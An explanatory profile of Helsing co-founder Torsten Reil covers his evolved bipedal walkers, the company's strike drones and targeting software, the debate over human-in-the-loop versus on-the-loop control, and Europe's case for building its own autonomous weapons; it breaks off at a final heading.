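# Torsten Reil of Helsing on military AI and European defence autonomy

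## Who is Torsten Reil, and why did he move from video games to military AI?

Torsten Reil is co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich company that makes AI software, strike drones and uncrewed aircraft for democratic governments. He trained as a biologist and began his career by getting simulated bodies to walk. He built a video-game company, NaturalMotion, on that kind of work and sold it in 2014. In March 2021 he started Helsing with Gundbert Scherf, a former adviser in the German defence ministry, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer. Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, called the company Europe's largest defence startup.

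### Evolved walkers and NaturalMotion

Reil took a biology degree at Oxford in 1998 and a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems at Sussex in 1999, then returned to Oxford for a doctorate in theoretical biology. There he worked on a problem in robotics and animation: a two-legged body falls over without constant control. Animators mostly avoided the problem by filming an actor and replaying the movement on a computer figure. Roboticists wrote controllers by hand as a sequence of phases (heel down, toe down, swing), which they had to retune for each gait. Reil and Husbands (2002), in *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, used artificial evolution to find the controller instead.

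Their walker was a pair of legs joined by a link, with no feet or torso, in a program that simulated rigid bodies faster than real time. Each hip could turn about two axes and each knee about one, so there were six movements to control. A network of ten artificial neurons controlled them. Each neuron received the outputs of the others, and its activity moved towards the weighted sum of those inputs at its own rate. Six of the neurons also set target angles for the joints, and simulated springs pulled the limbs towards them. Networks wired in loops like this tend to settle into a rhythm. Biologists call the natural version, the nerve circuit behind repeated movements such as walking, a central pattern generator.

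The behaviour of such a network depends on a little over a hundred numbers: the strengths of its connections, plus a speed and a bias for each neuron. Reil and Husbands began with fifty networks with randomly chosen numbers. Each network drove the legs for 50 simulated seconds, or until the body sank below a certain height. The score was the distance from the starting point, so walking in circles earned little. The program then replaced the worse half of the networks with copies of the better half, made small random changes (about one number per network) and ran the trials again. A full run took 120 generations.

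They did 100 runs. Ten produced a walker that stayed up for the whole 50 seconds, covering 20.6 metres on average, and in further trials these walkers could keep going indefinitely. In the other ninety, even the best network fell, after an average of 7.9 metres. Adding a reward for rhythmic activity raised the success rate to 80% but saved little computing time, because the failed runs had used little. Some walkers swung their knees and others kept them stiff, several had lopsided gaits, and a few walked backwards.

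The walkers could not sense their balance or the position of their limbs, and they could walk only on flat ground. When Reil and Husbands gave the walkers two "ears" and had them turn towards a sound, their gait became unstable close to the source. Reil and Husbands also warned of a "reality gap", meaning that a controller that works in simulation may have problems on a real robot because the simulated physics may not be accurate enough.

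For games and films that gap hardly matters. Reil co-founded NaturalMotion in 2001. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, says he dropped out of his doctorate to do so, but the biographical note printed with the 2002 paper still has him working towards the degree. The company's best-known engine, euphoria, simulates a character's body and works out its stumbles and falls while the game runs, whereas older games played back a recording. It is unclear how much of the evolutionary method survived in euphoria, but the general approach is the same. The 2002 paper had already noted, as a commercial advantage, that an evolved controller typically used about 0.5% of the processing power that graphics and physics needed. ETCentric's *Zynga Acquires NaturalMotion and Its Simulation Technology* (2014) linked the firm's technology to the *Lord of the Rings* films and the *Grand Theft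 Auto* games.

NaturalMotion later published its own mobile games, including *Clumsy Ninja* and *CSR Racing*, and had about 260 employees by early 2014 (AnimationXpress, *Zynga to Acquire Game Developer NaturalMotion*, 2014). On 30 January that year, the American games company Zynga announced that it would buy the firm for $527 million. The price consisted of $391 million in cash and about 39.8 million Zynga shares, 11.6 million of which were for staff who stayed on, according to a notice from NaturalMotion's lawyers (WilmerHale, *NaturalMotion Acquired by Zynga for $527 Million*, 2014). Zynga was struggling and announced 314 job cuts the same day (*Zynga deals for animation firm in rebound effort*, 2014). Reil, then 41, told his employees that the company would keep its brand and that Zynga's new managers shared its taste for high production quality (Reil, *Letter from NaturalMotion CEO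 and co-founder Torsten Reil*, 2014).

### Helsing's founders and products

Reil's two co-founders brought experience he lacked. Scherf had been a partner responsible for aerospace and defence at the consultancy McKinsey and, from 2014 to 2016, a special representative at the German defence ministry, according to Warsaw Security Forum's *Gundbert Scherf*. Köhler had worked on AI for healthcare, where he noticed that the methods for finding a drone in sensor data resemble those for finding cancer in a large CT scan. In 2017 he founded a deep-learning company, Hellsicht, which Helsing later absorbed.

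Reil and Scherf are co-chief executives, and Köhler is president and chief product officer. BeBeez placed Reil in the UK and the other two in Germany, based on their LinkedIn profiles. Their remarks at the company's first press day, described in Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025), showed a rough division of labour. Scherf talked about deterrence, targeting and the seabed. Reil talked about investment, ownership and keeping the company independent, and Köhler about AI research and the technology the products share. The same account attributes some remarks to Reil and Scherf jointly, which is one reason their views are hard to tell apart in the press.

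They sell strike drones, also called loitering munitions, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly to a target and destroy it by crashing into it with a warhead. The drones' main appeal is their low price. Contrary Research gives the example of the 31 American Abrams tanks, costing $10 million each, that reached Ukraine in 2023. Russian drones costing as little as $500 destroyed five of them, and within a year Ukraine had pulled the rest back from the front.

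A cheap drone's weak point is its reliance on radio. The pilot steers using video sent from the drone's camera, and the drone finds its position from satellite signals. An enemy transmitter can drown out both. This is called jamming, and it is part of electronic warfare, the contest over who can use the radio spectrum. One remedy is to have a computer on the drone do some of the pilot's work. It can navigate by comparing the ground below with a stored map, and can keep tracking a target after the radio link is lost.

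A weapon's autonomy is the share of its tasks (navigating, and finding, selecting and attacking a target) that it performs without a person. A system with a human "in the loop" needs a person to approve each attack, while one with a human "on the loop" acts by itself as a person supervises and can stop it. Simon Brunjes, who runs Helsing's land business, told journalists at the press day that the company's drones require a person to approve an attack.

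Helsing began as a software company and only later built its own aircraft. Its main products are these:

- Altra, software that combines data from drones and other sensors, proposes targets and passes them to weapons.
- HF-1, the earlier and cheaper of its two strike drones, with a plywood body, built with Ukrainian manufacturers.
- HX-2, a 12-kilogram strike drone of Helsing's own design, announced in December 2024, with a stated range of about 100 kilometres.
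- Cirra, electronic-warfare software for the Eurofighter combat jet.
- Centaur, an AI pilot for air combat, trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.
- Lura, software that picks out ships and submarines by their sound, and the SG-1 Fathom, an underwater glider that carries it.
- CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet in development, with a first flight planned for 2027.

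Cirra uses deep learning to classify radars it has not encountered before and estimate what they are doing. Fighter crews need to know which radars are scanning their aircraft, but a modern anti-aircraft radar can alter its signal through software, so a system looking for known signals may miss it. One part of Cirra runs in the aircraft during the mission, and another analyses the recorded signals on the ground afterwards. At the press day, Köhler responded to the criticism that Helsing does too many things at once by saying that the same program runs its AI models on the Eurofighter and on a small drone.

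Centaur is the product closest to Reil's own research. Like the evolved walkers, it is a controller developed by trial and error in a simulator, though with a different learning method.

### Crimea, Google and the duty of engineers

Reil says he began to turn towards defence in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine within weeks of the Zynga announcement. In remarks that Contrary Research quotes, he was struck by the "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general". He was also increasingly concerned that open societies were falling behind in the technologies that mattered.

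The second event came from his own industry. In March 2018, news emerged that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon project whose software identified objects in military drone footage. Within weeks, more than four thousand employees had signed an open letter saying "Google should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen engineers resigned, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Google Employees Push Back on Government Surveillance Contracts*. Google let the contract expire and, as The Next Web notes, adopted principles that ruled out work on weapons. Reil did not understand the decision. He argued that people who want to live in free societies and say what they like have to be able to protect those societies, and asked, "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?"

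The argument also assumes that a country's defence now depends on the kind of work Google engineers are good at. Helsing makes that claim in *Dedication To Mission*, a statement of its aims and ethics, which says that defence "has become a software problem". The company also gives a reason that Reil's remarks leave out. It argues that open societies that care about the ethics of these weapons cannot leave others to develop them, because whoever builds the technology settles many of the moral trade-offs inside it.

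This is a good argument against someone who wants the protection but would rather nobody did the work. It is weaker against an engineer who objects to a particular programme or customer. The 2018 Google letter was sweeping enough to be a fair target. A later letter, which The Next Web describes, was narrower. Its signatories wanted Google to refuse classified work because the company could not see or limit what the military did with its AI on networks cut off from the internet. A person could sign that letter and still accept everything Reil has said about open societies.

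His complaint also fits Google less well now than it did in 2018. In Fortune (2026), current and former Google employees say they have less leverage over military contracts than they had then, and some staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, have turned to a union to win it back. Reil also told the press day that Helsing was bringing European talent home from the big American technology companies, so his appeal to the conscience of their engineers is also a recruiting pitch. That doesn't make it wrong, and his account of Crimea and Google is at least consistent with the dates, since Helsing was nearly a year old when Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine.

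### Selling only to democracies

Helsing's rule is to sell only to democracies, which matters if the case for building weapons rests on protecting open societies. At first the founders relied on the Democracy Index, a yearly ranking of countries by the Economist's research arm, but according to Contrary Research it did not settle borderline cases or capture the moral standards a country keeps to in a conflict. Ukraine, where Helsing's drones have been used in war, is a difficult case because the index has for years classed it as a "hybrid regime", below both of its grades of democracy.

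The company now uses its own quantitative and qualitative guidelines. Helsing says that the decision is often straightforward and that, when it isn't, staff gather more context and follow a standard internal process so that people can hold the company to account later. Employees discuss difficult cases in regular ethics workshops, sometimes before any such customer has approached the company. The founders make the final decision.

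This has some substance, but outsiders can't check much of it. Helsing gives no threshold in its ethics statement and names no country it has refused. It also doesn't say what would happen to weapons already delivered if a customer stopped being a democracy, which is perhaps the harder case for hardware with a long service life.

### The musicians' objection

The loudest public objection to Helsing has come from musicians, over its funding from Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify. In 20VC's podcast interview *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), Reil described a first round of €8.5 million, followed shortly by €100 million from Ek, according to the summary in Video Highlight's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder*. Ek decided quickly, and the money let Helsing hire the people it wanted without chasing small grants.

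When the news came out in November 2021, some artists called for a boycott of Spotify, objecting that the income from streaming their music was going into military technology. In June 2025 Ek's investment firm, Prima Materia, led another funding round, worth €600 million. By then Ek was Helsing's chairman, and the company had begun making strike drones. This time well-known acts left Spotify. The American band Deerhoof announced that it was removing its music, and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed in July. In September Massive Attack asked its label to do the same, complaining that fans' money and musicians' work ended up funding lethal technology.

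Ek invested through Prima Materia, and Spotify has no stake in the deal. But his fortune comes from Spotify, whose business depends on music, so the artists were right that their work had indirectly helped fund the investment. They object partly to the weapons and partly to the lack of consent, and Reil addresses only the weapons in his argument. Unlike engineers who join Helsing, musicians with songs on Spotify had not chosen to contribute to weapons, and they could withdraw only by giving up listeners.

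Ek told the *Financial Times* in June 2025 that he expected criticism but was not concerned about it, and that he was convinced the investment was right for Europe. Helsing denied a separate claim that its technology was being used in wars other than the one in Ukraine. It said European countries had its systems only for deterrence and for defence against Russia in Ukraine. Reil seems not to have replied publicly to the musicians.

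## How much does Reil think a weapon should decide for itself?

Reil wants people to keep control of attacks, but he accepts two kinds of control that differ greatly in practice. At the Bloomberg Tech Summit in London on 21 October 2025, he called for a human in the loop or, for mass deployments, a human on the loop. The remark comes from a machine-written summary of his talk, so the wording is less reliable than the substance. Bloomberg's own report, *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025), led with his forecast that most European defence startups would fail.

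If an operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off and does not respond, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. Reil's allowance for mass deployments also covers more than it seems to, because Helsing markets its drones as cheap enough for armies to send in large numbers.

It is unclear whether he has changed his mind since. In February 2026 he spoke to Table.Today about the first flight of the CA-1 Europa, the uncrewed combat jet, which should be ready for operations in 2029 according to Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026). Such a jet will make the question harder. Stephanie Lingemann, who runs Helsing's air business, told journalists at the July 2025 press day that only an AI pilot could calculate an evasive turn at the last second. She was talking about dodging a missile, but a distant supervisor would have just as little time to veto a shot.

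Scherf is more absolute than Reil. He has denied that Helsing builds autonomous killing machines and said that no machine makes decisions for people, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Urges Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*. His statement fits a system with a human in the loop but is hard to reconcile with one that attacks unless somebody stops it.

### From sensor to strike

An attack with Helsing's products starts when the Altra software proposes a target. In September 2025 Helsing announced that it would pair Altra with SitaWare, command software from the Danish firm Systematic. Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025) describes how SitaWare helps a headquarters compile target lists, write plans and orders, assign strike drones and keep aircraft out of each other's way. The two companies already work together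 on Project ASGARD, which aims to improve the British Army's targeting and strikes. Software has therefore helped determine which targets are on the list and which drones could reach them before an officer approves a strike.

In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), reporters joined a Ukrainian crew on a test mission near Pokrovsk. The pilot and commander, call sign Black, told them his crew normally flies towards a target that reconnaissance drone pilots have pointed out. The HX-2 can also identify targets itself. Once the pilot confirms the AI's choice, the drone flies the rest of the way alone.

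Black added that the HX-2 can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. The software may correctly recognise a truck, but the pilot still has to notice if it has already burned out before confirming it as a target. The pilot probably couldn't correct a mistake later, because they no longer fly the drone after confirmation.

### A link lost after confirmation

A year earlier Brunjes, Helsing's land chief, had given an account that sounded stricter. Resilience Media reported from the press day that, according to him, a drone that loses contact with the command post is programmed to abort the attack and return to where it last had contact. A person must then approve the attack again.

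The two accounts are compatible if Brunjes was describing a link lost before the pilot confirms the target and Black was describing the flight after confirmation. But Brunjes spoke of aborting an attack, which sounds as if the attack has already begun. It is unclear from these accounts what an HX-2 does if jamming cuts the link ten seconds after the pilot has confirmed the target. Helsing may also have changed the rule between 2025 and 2026, or it may let customers choose the setting.

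Both possible answers have drawbacks. If the drone turns back when it loses contact, an enemy can protect a target by putting a jammer beside it. That would undo much of the HX-2's advertised advantage, since Helsing's launch announcement, carried by Defence Industry Europe's *HX-2*, presented the on-board AI as a defence against jamming. If the drone flies on, it acts on an approval that nobody can withdraw. At an illustrative speed of 180 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses contact three kilometres from a target truck still has a minute to fly, which is long enough for a bus to pull up beside the truck.

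Black said that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare, and Helsing told DW that it was adapting the drone to Russia's constantly changing jamming methods.

Jamming also constantly pushes armies toward more autonomy. An army that keeps losing drones because the operator's approval never reaches them will want to approve attacks earlier, while the radio still works, or stop requiring approval. Earlier approval formally keeps a person in the loop, but the drone flies alone for longer and the approver's information about the target is older by the time of the attack.

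A human on the loop is in a worse position, because that person's only control is being able to contact the drone and stop it. If jamming cuts that contact, the drone becomes fully autonomous unless it is programmed to abort. Aborting keeps it under control, but one good jammer could then turn back a whole swarm. Reil's formula for mass deployments therefore depends heavily on what the drones do when they lose contact, which the formula by itself doesn't specify.

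### Thirty seconds for each target

Human approval also becomes harder as the number of targets grows. Suppose software proposes 20 targets to one operator in ten minutes. If checking the images properly takes two minutes per target, the operator can check only five in that time. The other fifteen must wait if there is a human in the loop, and some will drive away. With a human on the loop, those fifteen attacks go ahead without anyone having checked them.

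Three more operators would restore the two minutes. The time for each decision therefore depends on staffing as well as technology, and an army that says it has no time for approval may have too few operators.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its DELTA combat system supports the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026). Helsing's staff said at the press day that they had been told in a briefing that the German army alone would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. People might still be able to review that many. If each system needed one approval and a hundred operators shared the work, each operator would have 20 decisions a day.

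The daily total therefore doesn't force an army to put its people on the loop. The difficulty comes when many drones arrive together to overwhelm a defence and all the decisions fall within the same few minutes. Reil presumably means this when he speaks of mass deployments. That exception is much narrower than "any war in which we use a lot of drones", and it would help if he said which he means.

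### Brunjes's wartime exception

At the press day, Brunjes said it was technically possible to remove the person from the sequence, but that Helsing had decided on moral grounds not to support full autonomy or decisions that pass from one machine to another. He said he had personally seen targets near the Ukrainian front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a human to decide in such places.

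He then said that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question", in Resilience Media's paraphrase. An enemy without these scruples might have capabilities that a more careful side could not match. Brunjes thought a country should be aware of these ethical questions but could not let itself lose a war over them.

These are Brunjes's words, not Reil's. Reil sets the limit by the scale of the deployment and Brunjes by the kind of war, though the two would often coincide. Brunjes did not say that Helsing would remove the person, but he left that possibility open, which makes the limit a policy for present conditions rather than a fixed one.

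His moral reason would still apply in a larger war. Lithuania also has kindergartens near roads, and more civilians would be at risk. However, if keeping the rule meant defeat and occupation, a government could argue that autonomous strikes would do less harm overall. That's a serious argument, but any country at war can make it. Ukraine, already in a full-scale war with Russia, could make it today. Brunjes seems to mean a war in which Germany and its allies are fighting. Helsing's European customers are stocking drones to deter that war, so the commitment is weakest in the case they are buying for.

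A customer may also want more autonomy than Helsing's staff would choose. Germany, which has ordered strike drones from the company, loosened its language on human control in 2026. In 2020 the government told parliament that a human being must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon. The German armed forces state in their new AI concept that human control is not the same as human interaction, Eckert (2026) reported in *Autonome Waffen* for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV.

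The defence ministry still says that people decide whether to use military force. It gave Eckert two examples of what a system might do without further human involvement. A ship's defences might engage incoming missiles, drones or attack boats after a person has released them to do so, and a system might lay down suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. The second example goes much further because an enemy position, unlike a missile, usually has people in it. The ministry gave no general answer when asked which steps of an attack a person must always decide.

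If Berlin asked for an HX-2 that worked like this, Helsing would have to choose between Brunjes's rule and its home government. Armin Papperger, who heads the much larger arms company Rheinmetall, favours an international ban on AI deciding to use weapons, according to Tageblatt's *Rheinmetall-Chef ist für Verbot von KI-Waffeneinsatz* (2026).

### Workshops, a council and Clarity

Reil also cites Helsing's ethics workshops and a council as internal safeguards. Contrary Research describes the workshops as helping decide whom to arm. It is less clear that they govern how much a weapon may do by itself.

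Outsiders can learn that these bodies exist, but to judge how they work they would need to know who sits on the council, whether it has ever stopped a feature and whether it can overrule the founders. If the founders make the final decision, both bodies are advisory. The staff may be a stronger check than either. Scherf says that many of them did not come from the arms industry and want to be able to stand behind the products morally. Helsing has to compete for engineers, so it has a practical reason to listen to them.

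Helsing's Clarity platform, launched on 11 November 2026, gathers sensor feeds, public sources, written reports and data from a unit's existing systems, and hundreds of specialised AI agents analyse the material in parallel. Before Clarity proposes a target, independent sources must agree, the system's confidence must be high and an operator must confirm. The operator also reviews the evidence, decides which targets to attack and must approve each one before its data go to a weapon. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’*, the system logs every decision under the name of the person who made it.

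In principle, this keeps a human in the loop, and it is a fairly demanding version because the operator can inspect evidence as well as press a button. The named record should make it harder for an officer to blame the software afterwards. But it doesn't give the officer more time to decide, and an operator with 30 seconds for each target would still make hurried decisions, even if every one were recorded.

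Separate sources can agree and still be wrong, as when two drones film the same decoy. Helsing says that its agents share one evidence base and one ontology, a common scheme for how the data fit together, so an error in the shared base could also reach many agents at once. How much the rule on agreement between sources protects anyone depends on how Clarity tests for independence.

Helsing has not disclosed whether any armed force uses Clarity or when it will enter service. Stenlund (2026) reported in *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* that Clarity has been tested in Ukraine. According to EconoTimes, it runs on the customer's own computers, and the customer controls its data, models and operation. The customer will presumably keep the decision records too. An army could use those records to investigate a bad strike, but the public would depend on the army to publish what it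 found. It is unclear whether a customer could switch off one of the approval steps.

### Does approval amount to control?

Several independent researchers doubt that even approving every decision gives a person real control. LASR, a British AI-security laboratory, expresses this doubt in the title *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025). The German researcher Jutta Weber considers ethical warfare with autonomous weapons hardly possible and wants clear limits on their use, according to MOZ's *Rüstung*.

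The most precise tool for this argument comes from a paper on AI in general, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025). It borrows the idea of an oracle machine from the theory of computation, meaning a computer that can query an outside source and use the answers. Here the source is a person, and what matters is when the machine queries them and how it uses the reply. The paper distinguishes three kinds of human involvement: trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction in which person and machine work on the problem together. It also finds an unavoidable trade-off between assigning legal responsibility and explaining technically what the AI did.

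A pilot's confirmation of the target the HX-2 has chosen looks like the single action at the end. The pilot can say no, but has no part in how the software chose that truck. Supervising a swarm is close to trivial monitoring, since the result is the same as if nobody were there unless the supervisor intervenes. Clarity might reach the third level if an operator can question the evidence and send the agents back to look again. If the operator only approves a finished file, that approval is a better-documented version of the pilot's confirmation.

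The objection is that "a human approved it" can describe very different amounts of human judgement. To refuse a machine's bad proposal, a person needs time and some knowledge that didn't come from that machine. Eckert reports that in some recent American strikes on Iran and Israeli strikes on Gaza, people took part only in the order to attack, while target selection and the attack itself were automated. Oelschläger, in Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), complains that armed forces are handing over target selection with hardly any debate about ethics or international law.

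The best reply is that without such software, soldiers have to go through drone video frame by frame, often tired and under fire. Scherf argues that AI can take over this search and leave them more time for the decision, and that the resulting strikes can be more precise than those of people working under pressure. A speaker in Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act* argues more broadly that a clearer view of the battlefield and greater accuracy help armed forces keep to ethical criteria. On this view, an army that refuses better technology gives up a means of sparing civilians.

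Part of that is surely right, since a drone that hits the truck it was aimed at is better than a shell that lands somewhere in the street. But another speaker in the same discussion, who had once expected algorithms to clear the fog of war, found that the battlefield in Ukraine was transparent and still lethal. Scherf's point about time also holds only if commanders let operators keep the minutes the software saves. Commanders could instead use that time to attack more targets.

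The reply is about precision, meaning whether the weapon hits the chosen target, but the objection is partly about control, meaning whether a person really chose that target. The objection is weak when a pilot watches live video, confirms one target and can still call the drone back. It is much stronger when a supervisor has fifteen unexamined attacks in progress, which is the arrangement Reil accepts for mass deployments. Knowing how often operators reject the software's proposals would help to settle the cases in between. A rejection rate near zero could mean excellent software or inattentive operators, and an army could find out which by inserting some false targets. Clarity's record of decisions ought to make the rejections easy to count.

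### The UN talks in late 2026

International law could in principle define how much control is enough, but governments have not agreed on a definition. They discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In September 2026 an expert group adopted a non-binding text. Fersen (2026) recounts in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording until the last night, and that Washington especially wanted leeway on the exercise of human judgement. Germany argued in the Geneva talks that a person need not have permanent direct control.

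Supporters of a treaty then put their hopes in a review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules. Halfway through the week, campaigners at Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

At about two in the morning on 21 November, the final night, states would still have negotiated an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University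 of London, called the result a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that governments have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a significant achievement. For now, no treaty specifies for Helsing whether a human on the loop is enough, or what a drone must do when it loses contact. Its customers will decide that country by country, which is partly why Reil argues that Europe should set its own limits on autonomy.

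## Why does Reil want Europe to build its own autonomous weapons, and how?

At Helsing's July 2025 press day, Reil said that Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most into storage, according to Resilience Media. He thinks Europe has to assume that Putin intends to use them, and "probably not in Ukraine". Europe lacks the soldiers and hardware to respond with a similar force, so he and Scherf want weapons with ten or a hundred times the impact. This means cheap drones with good software, in numbers large enough to deter an attack. Reil also wants Europeans to build them, so that they control the technology and decide how much it may do without a person.

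In Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025), Reil said that by the autumn, incursions into Polish and Estonian airspace had started "to sharpen people's minds", and that governments now felt an urgency about buying weapons that many had perhaps not felt a year earlier. Germany plans to raise its defence spending in steps to 3.5% of GDP by 2029.

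### Simple aircraft, complicated software

Scherf has explained the industrial side of the argument more fully than Reil. In Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, he said that European arms manufacturers were already working two or three shifts and still struggled to raise output because conventional weapons have complex hardware. If the hardware is simpler and software provides more of the capability, factories can make more weapons. He calls the result "autonomous mass". At the press day, he and Reil described the same idea as inverting a triangle. They said older firms build a complex aircraft or vehicle and add software to support it, while Helsing starts with the sensors and the autonomy and builds a simple machine to carry them.

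Price is part of the HX-2 drone's appeal. It should cost around $30,000, a sixth of the price of a Javelin anti-tank missile, and has 20 times the range, according to *Could a German startup disrupt Europe's arms industry* (2025). A Storm Shadow cruise missile costs about $1 million, as much as 33 HX-2s, but it flies 300 kilometres, three times as far, and the drone won't replace it. Helsing has since applied the same reasoning to air defence. *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones* (Sprenger, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company offered a pair of missiles to shoot down these attack drones at under $100,000 a shot.

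Researchers with no commercial stake in drones give this view some support. Touret (2025), in *Design, Destroy, Dominate*, argues that the scale of drone use on both sides in Ukraine appears to amount to a military revolution, comparable to the arrival of motor vehicles in the last century. The EU's security institute was more sceptical. EUISS (2024) concluded that drones may not be a "magic bullet", and that Ukraine's difficulty had shifted from the quantity of drones to training pilots, getting enough of the better models and keeping up with countermeasures. This counts against the idea that numbers alone win wars, but it helps Helsing's case, since an autonomous drone should need less skill from its pilot.

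### How many drones would Germany need?

At the press day, Helsing's staff estimated how many systems "mass" would require. At the wartime rate in their briefing, up to 2,000 systems a day, the German army would need 120,000 to last 60 days. The staff also expected Russian intelligence to know where many of the depots were, and Russian strikes to destroy 40 to 50% of the stock in the first hours. To have 120,000 left, the army would have to start with 200,000 if it lost 40%, or 240,000 if it lost half. The staff estimated that it would need "nearer 200,000" to hold out for 60 days while factories raised production.

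At the HX-2's expected price, 200,000 drones would cost $6 billion and 240,000 $7.2 billion, though a real stockpile would include both cheaper and more expensive systems.

These totals depend heavily on the assumed daily use and loss rate. They assume the army uses 2,000 drones on each of the 60 days, but 2,000 is the most it would use in a day. If the average were 1,000, the army would need 100,000 to 120,000 drones. Even at 2,000 a day, an army that spread its drones over many small sites and lost only 10% could start with about 133,000. Buying 67,000 fewer drones would free $2 billion for storage, trucks and guards. Resilience Media does not name the person who gave the briefing, and a drone manufacturer has no particular reason to look for a cheaper plan.

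Building a stock of 200,000 drones in three years would mean making about 5,600 a month. A factory making, say, 1,000 a month would need almost 17 years. Helsing plans a network of "Resilience Factories". National Technology News' *Helsing to open UK’s first resilience factory to produce AI-powered mini submarines* describes these as plants that use local suppliers and workers, so that each country has its own production.

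At the press day, Brunjes, the land chief, showed journalists a drone's core frame, which takes around 45 minutes to assemble without motors or electronics. If one person assembles each frame, 200,000 frames would take 150,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for a hundred people. Frames are therefore unlikely to limit production, but motors, electronics, batteries and warheads might, so the frame's assembly time is a poor guide to how many finished drones a factory produces each month.

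Stockpiled drones also become outdated because Russia keeps changing its jamming methods. A drone that works in 2026 may need a different radio by 2028, and a software update can't replace hardware such as an antenna. This favours a smaller stock and factories that can expand quickly, provided somebody pays to keep those factories open in peacetime.

### Would a stockpile deter Russia?

Deterrence of this kind depends on convincing Moscow that an attack would fail. Suppose one HX-2 in ten destroys a tank. Destroying a year's output of 1,500 tanks would then take 15,000 drones, costing $450 million. If jamming and decoys cut the rate to one in fifty, it would take 75,000 drones and $2.25 billion. That is still cheap compared with a tank army, but it would use up more than half of the 120,000 drones that survive the opening strikes. The case for mass therefore depends heavily on this rate,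 which neither side can know before a war.

The founders also stress speed, saying that an army can launch a large drone strike very quickly, while allied tanks might take days or weeks to arrive. But an HX-2 has a range of about 100 kilometres, so this applies only to drones already near the border. Drones kept in Lithuania would be ready at once but close to Russian missiles, and trucks would have to bring forward any kept more safely in Bavaria. Even then, drones would keep some of their speed advantage, because a truckload of 12-kilogram drones moves far more easily than a tank battalion.

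More seriously, if Russia could destroy up to half the stock in the first hours, as estimated, it would have a reason in a crisis to attack before the drones left their depots. A badly stored stockpile could therefore make war more likely. Dispersing the drones would reduce both that danger and the cost, so it is odd to plan on buying extra drones to cover the losses instead.

Russia can also build drones in large numbers. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) agree with Reil that the time for Europe to develop its own drone industry "is now", but add that the spread of such industries is itself a security challenge for NATO. Helsing's new interceptors, for example, are a response to the cheap drones Russia sends in bulk. Drones can still help deter Russia, because a Russian general facing 100,000 of them would have to plan for them, and Europe would be worse off with neither drones nor tanks.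 But drones can't occupy a town, and a government that bought them instead of troops would be relying on punishing an advance it couldn't physically block.

### What Reil means by sovereignty

Reil said in October 2025 that Europe should develop "homegrown systems that we control". For him, that control covers the whole technology and "the ethics side of it", meaning how much autonomy Europeans will accept.

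Helsing says in its ethics statement that the builder of a weapon settles many of the moral trade-offs. A government can write rules for an imported drone too, but if it can't read or change the code, it has to take the manufacturer's word for how the drone behaves.

This is a good reason to want access to the code, but a weaker one to want a European manufacturer, because a closed system from Munich would raise the same problem. A German ministry can at least regulate a German company and hold its managers to account, but that doesn't help it inspect hidden code. Reil's "we" is also imprecise, because Europe has no common army and no common rule on autonomy. Austria, which has pushed for treaty talks, may want tighter limits than a country on Russia's border.

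Reil doesn't ask for complete independence. At the same event, he and Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a managing director at the American venture firm General Catalyst, accepted allied suppliers where Europe can't do the work itself. Zu Fürstenberg named the American Patriot air-defence system and the F-35 fighter as cases for cooperation. She also said that the drone industry's dependencies on China "are actually critical to resolve". She was speaking about the industry in general, so her remark doesn't establish that Helsing's drones contain Chinese parts, but it applies to any plan for 200,000 drones. If the motors or their magnets came from China, Beijing could slow the programme by holding back exports, even if the software were European.

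Air Street Press' *How not to build a drone*, an investor's essay on the slow, multinational Eurodrone programme, makes the sharper objection that truly sovereign defence technology is rarely achievable. If the United States stopped supporting everything it had sold to Europe, one independent drone programme would not make up for the loss. Scherf partly concedes this. He said at the press day that Europe must be able to find targets itself, in almost real time from space, and a strike drone is of limited use to an army that can't. Still, Europe can reduce its dependence gradually, and cheap drones are a sensible place to start.

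### The source code for CFSN
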